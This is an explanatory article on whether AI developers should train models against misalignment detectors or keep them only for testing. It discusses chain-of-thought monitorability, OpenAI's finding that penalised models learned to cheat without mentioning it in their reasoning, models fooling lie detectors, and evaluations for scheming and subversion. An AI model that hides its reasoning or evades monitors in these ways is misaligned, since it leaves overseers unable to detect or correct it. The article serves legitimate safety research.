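Training does better than discarding the flagged models only if it fixes more than 83% of them. Of the 60 models that passed at first, 83% are aligned, so adding the retrained models raises the aligned share only if more than 83% of them are aligned.

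The experiments with lie-detector penalties produced mostly honest models in some settings and mostly undetected lies in others, so the true share could be almost anything. The developer can't use the detector to find out which row of the table applies, because all 100 models pass it in every row.

### The cost of starting again

Discarding models costs money. In the example above, the developer needs an average of 1.67 runs for each model that passes. With MacDermott's numbers, the average is 5.6 runs, and there is a 14% chance that the first ten models all fail. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?*, a reply to MacDermott, describes a case in which each training run costs $10 billion and the organisation gives up after discarding several models. At that price, MacDermott's procedure would cost $56 billion on average. A developer who can afford only one run needs that run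 to produce an aligned model, so keeping the test informative is less useful.

The calculation also treats the runs as independent. According to the reply, they would probably share most of their design, and even different ideas come from the same community of researchers, so each failure is evidence that the remaining methods are bad too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no method on the list works, and a 50% chance that each works 20% of the time. The first model still has a 10% chance of being aligned, or 50% if it passes. But if no method works, a developer who keeps trying will eventually accept a misaligned model. Overall, the accepted model is aligned 35% of the time, falling to 21% if the first pass comes on the tenth attempt.

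MacDermott accepts that selection does little if aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned, and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has only a 2% chance of being aligned. He suggests that several independent tests could together be as good as one very good test. Seven such tests, each of which 80% of aligned models and 40% of misaligned ones pass, would raise that chance to 56%, but the developer would need about 270 runs to find one model that passed all seven.

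### Repeated selection as optimisation

Rejecting models is a form of optimisation, though a weaker one than gradient training. If a fraction *a* of models pass, keeping only those makes any particular kind of model at most 1/*a* times as common as before. In the example with 100 runs, 60% of models pass, so misaligned models that the detector misses go from 10% of the total to 17%. If one run in a million produced a model that fooled the detector in some elaborate way, selection would raise the proportion to at most 1.67 in a million. Gradient training has no such limit, because it can move a model step by step towards a weakness in the detector.

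The limit is weaker if the developer selects repeatedly. Suppose each round starts with slightly changed versions of the models that passed the previous round, and 60% pass every time. After ten rounds, a particular kind of model could be about 165 times more common than without selection.

Developers can overfit to a validation test. MacDermott notes that they use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and that they usually look for the highest score instead of accepting any score above a threshold. He says that in practice this is much less of a problem than overfitting to training data. One reason is that a pass or fail gives the developer at most one bit of information per run, while a gradient gives a direction for every weight at every step.

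*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?* recommends using a good test on throwaway training runs to identify bad training methods. This wastes fewer runs than picking methods at random, but some of the methods that pass will be ones whose failures the test misses. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly argue that selecting against any one reward model has limited benefit.

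### The case for keeping the estimate out of training

A developer always needs a way to check whether training worked, and a good score from the detector they trained on is little help. MacDermott goes further and calls training on a misalignment detector doomed.

Researchers have especially wanted to protect the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring this reasoning as a chance to catch models that intend to misbehave. The paper warns that this chance may be fragile, and recommends that developers of the most capable models consider how their decisions affect it. An OpenAI study from March 2025 found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could teach it to cheat without writing about it.

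Some supporters of this position also worry about the burden of proof. One argued online that if a training method seems to remove bad behaviour, companies will use it until somebody shows that it only hides the behaviour. Nobody may be able to show this without a detector that wasn't used in the training.

A signal can become less informative even if nobody trains on it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models can do tasks without written reasoning and how far they can control what their written reasoning says. Better pretraining and some architecture changes made models better at working without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase their control over it. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how easily the reasoning can be monitored, but concludes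 that monitoring will get harder as models become more capable.

### Training on some estimators and holding out others

An essay posted online in 2026 argues for dividing estimators between training and testing. Its author points out that developers already train models on proxies for good behaviour, such as a judge's opinion of their answers, and thinks this has made current models fairly well aligned. If a developer trains a model on several strong estimators with different weaknesses, the model may learn to behave well more easily than it learns to fool them all. The author is tentative about this, and so recommends keeping other estimators for testing.

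It also suggests alternatives to penalising each bad answer. For example, a judge that detects misbehaviour could describe the general principle the model violated, and the developer could train the model to follow that principle. The author thinks this is less likely than penalties to teach the model to hide the misbehaviour.

The plan works only if the held-out estimators catch what the training estimators miss. In the example with 100 runs, suppose training on detector A fixes half of the 40 flagged models. All 100 now pass A, but 30 are still misaligned. The developer then uses detector B, which was not used in training. On the original models, B also flagged 40 of the 50 misaligned ones and no aligned ones.

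| | B's errors are independent of A's | B misses every model that A misses |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models B flagged before training | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Misaligned models B flags after training | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Misaligned share of the models that pass both | 8% | 30% |

B's accuracy on the original models is the same in both columns, so it doesn't reveal the problem. The developer can learn more by testing B on the ten misaligned models that A originally missed. An independent B would catch about eight, and a B with the same errors would catch none. But this check is limited, because training may produce models that A misses for a new reason, and B's errors may not be independent of A's on those.

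Two probes fitted to the same examples, or two judges built from the same language model, are likely to share errors, as reward models in an ensemble did. One reader of the essay asked for several held-out tests and no training on anything similar to them. The essay's author agreed that held-out tests matter, but thought it might be worth using tests more closely related to the training signals if that let developers remove much more bad behaviour.

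Researchers could measure how far the errors of different detection methods overlap. A commenter on the essay proposed training a model against one of several methods for detecting misalignment, then measuring how much less the model misbehaves and how much worse the other methods have become at detecting the misbehaviour that remains.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose another way to leave the monitor out of training. They reward a model for reasoning that makes its output easier to predict, which requires no monitor or labels. They and their colleagues tested this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor, and it improved monitoring in all three. It also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not become harder to monitor. A model could still write reasoning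 that predicts its answers well but leaves out why it gives them.

### The case for training on a reliable estimate

ARC intends to train models to lower its estimate of the probability of catastrophe, if it can make the estimator reliable enough. The best argument for this is that testing can only find safe models that ordinary training already produces. If one run in 1,000 produces a model without some rare failure, a developer with a perfect test would still need about 1,000 runs to find it, and if every run produces a model with that failure, the test will reject them all. Training on an accurate estimate might remove the failure in a single run.

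Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* also allows for training against detectors to study how to prevent or remove misalignment. It says this is more useful the more robust the detector is.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?* uses Bayes' rule to compare the two approaches:

odds that a passing model is aligned = (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass) × odds before the test.

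In the example with 100 runs, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 1 before the test. All aligned models pass, as do 20% of misaligned ones, so the odds for a passing model are 5 to 1. Suppose training on the detector makes every model pass but also raises the odds before the test to 9 to 1. The detector can no longer distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones, but a model has a 90% chance of being aligned, compared with 83% when the detector is used only to select models. The developer would be better off, but would need other evidence to know that.

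The reply suggests that training might raise the odds this much because, early on, a model may be too weak to fool the test and its values may still be easy to change. A penalty could then steer it towards good values that persist as it becomes more capable. The reply also disputes the importance of MacDermott's assumption that passing and failing models have similar weights. The effect of training also depends on the rest of the loss. If the ordinary loss is already 10 units lower for misaligned models that fail the test than for those that pass, a penalty of 1 unit for failing may make little difference.

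A badly chosen test could favor misaligned models. Suppose the developer gives higher scores to models that confess fewer mistakes. A mostly aligned model that reports its small mistakes would score worse than a dishonest one that denies making any. Passing would then be evidence that the model was misaligned, and choosing a model by this test would be worse than using the first one trained.

The case for training supports ARC's plan only if the estimator stays accurate for the models that training produces.

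### Using a model's internals in training

Neel Nanda argues that researchers should investigate training on signals from inside a model, because some goals are easier to specify using those signals than using behaviour. For example, two models might give the same honest answer, one because it is honest and the other because it has recognised that it is being tested. A grader that sees only the answer would give both full marks. An interpretability tool might detect the difference, and training could then reward the answer that came from honesty.

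He also objects to treating internals as a special case. All training optimises some proxy for what the developer wants, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid it on internals. An internal signal doesn't have to withstand every possible attack. It only has to be harder to break than the desired behaviour is to learn, because gradient descent tends to take the easiest route.

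A critic replied that a model's internal activity produces its reasoning text, which in turn influences its answers. A developer who trains on the answers can therefore still check the reasoning, and one who trains on both can still check the internal activity. A developer who trains on the internal activity may have no earlier stage to check. Nanda answered that interpretability includes many tools, and that breaking one kind of probe might leave others working.

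Nanda stops short of recommending this kind of training in general. He doesn't trust existing lie detectors, and he worries more about probes that the developer keeps refitting during training than about frozen ones, because continued pressure could eventually leave nothing that a probe can read. If the probe is frozen, he expects the developer could probably fit a new one afterwards. In the earlier experiments, refitting helped remove bad behaviour, so the method that works best for training may also do the most damage to later tests. Nanda wants researchers to measure this damage before companies use the method on their most capable models, and in his essay he didn't expect them to do so soon.

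### What developers say they do

OpenAI's guidelines recommend training on a model's behaviour but not on its reasoning. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend adjusting graders to penalise models that try to exploit their test environments. They also recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitors that read it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI expects them to change.

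A model can still be trained on its reasoning even when graders can't see it. In an OpenAI method called deliberative alignment, the model first learns to imitate reasoning and answers from a copy of itself that was told to consider the relevant safety rules. A judge that can't see the reasoning then scores the model's answers. The 2026 essay describes the first stage as probably safe, but one of its critics objects that OpenAI hasn't shown that the method avoids hidden reasoning. The essay also reports that, according to an Anthropic researcher, Anthropic keeps the reasoning from the judge, but that the company has repeatedly trained on reasoning by accident.

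OpenAI also uses safety tests to accept or reject models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal use and public release) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next one. The paper says OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI says it also measures how easily monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, during training and before deployment. If a developer keeps modifying a rejected model until it passes the same review, the review becomes part of the optimisation.

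Outside evaluators have begun to ask what a model's training rewarded as well as how the model behaves. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developer's alignment and control measures:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
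3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect reasoning about it.

The second claim is much weaker without the first, because a model rewarded in training for looking safe would probably do well in evaluations.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo and three other outside assessors, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and detection. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models' internals to monitor training runs. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential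 information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.
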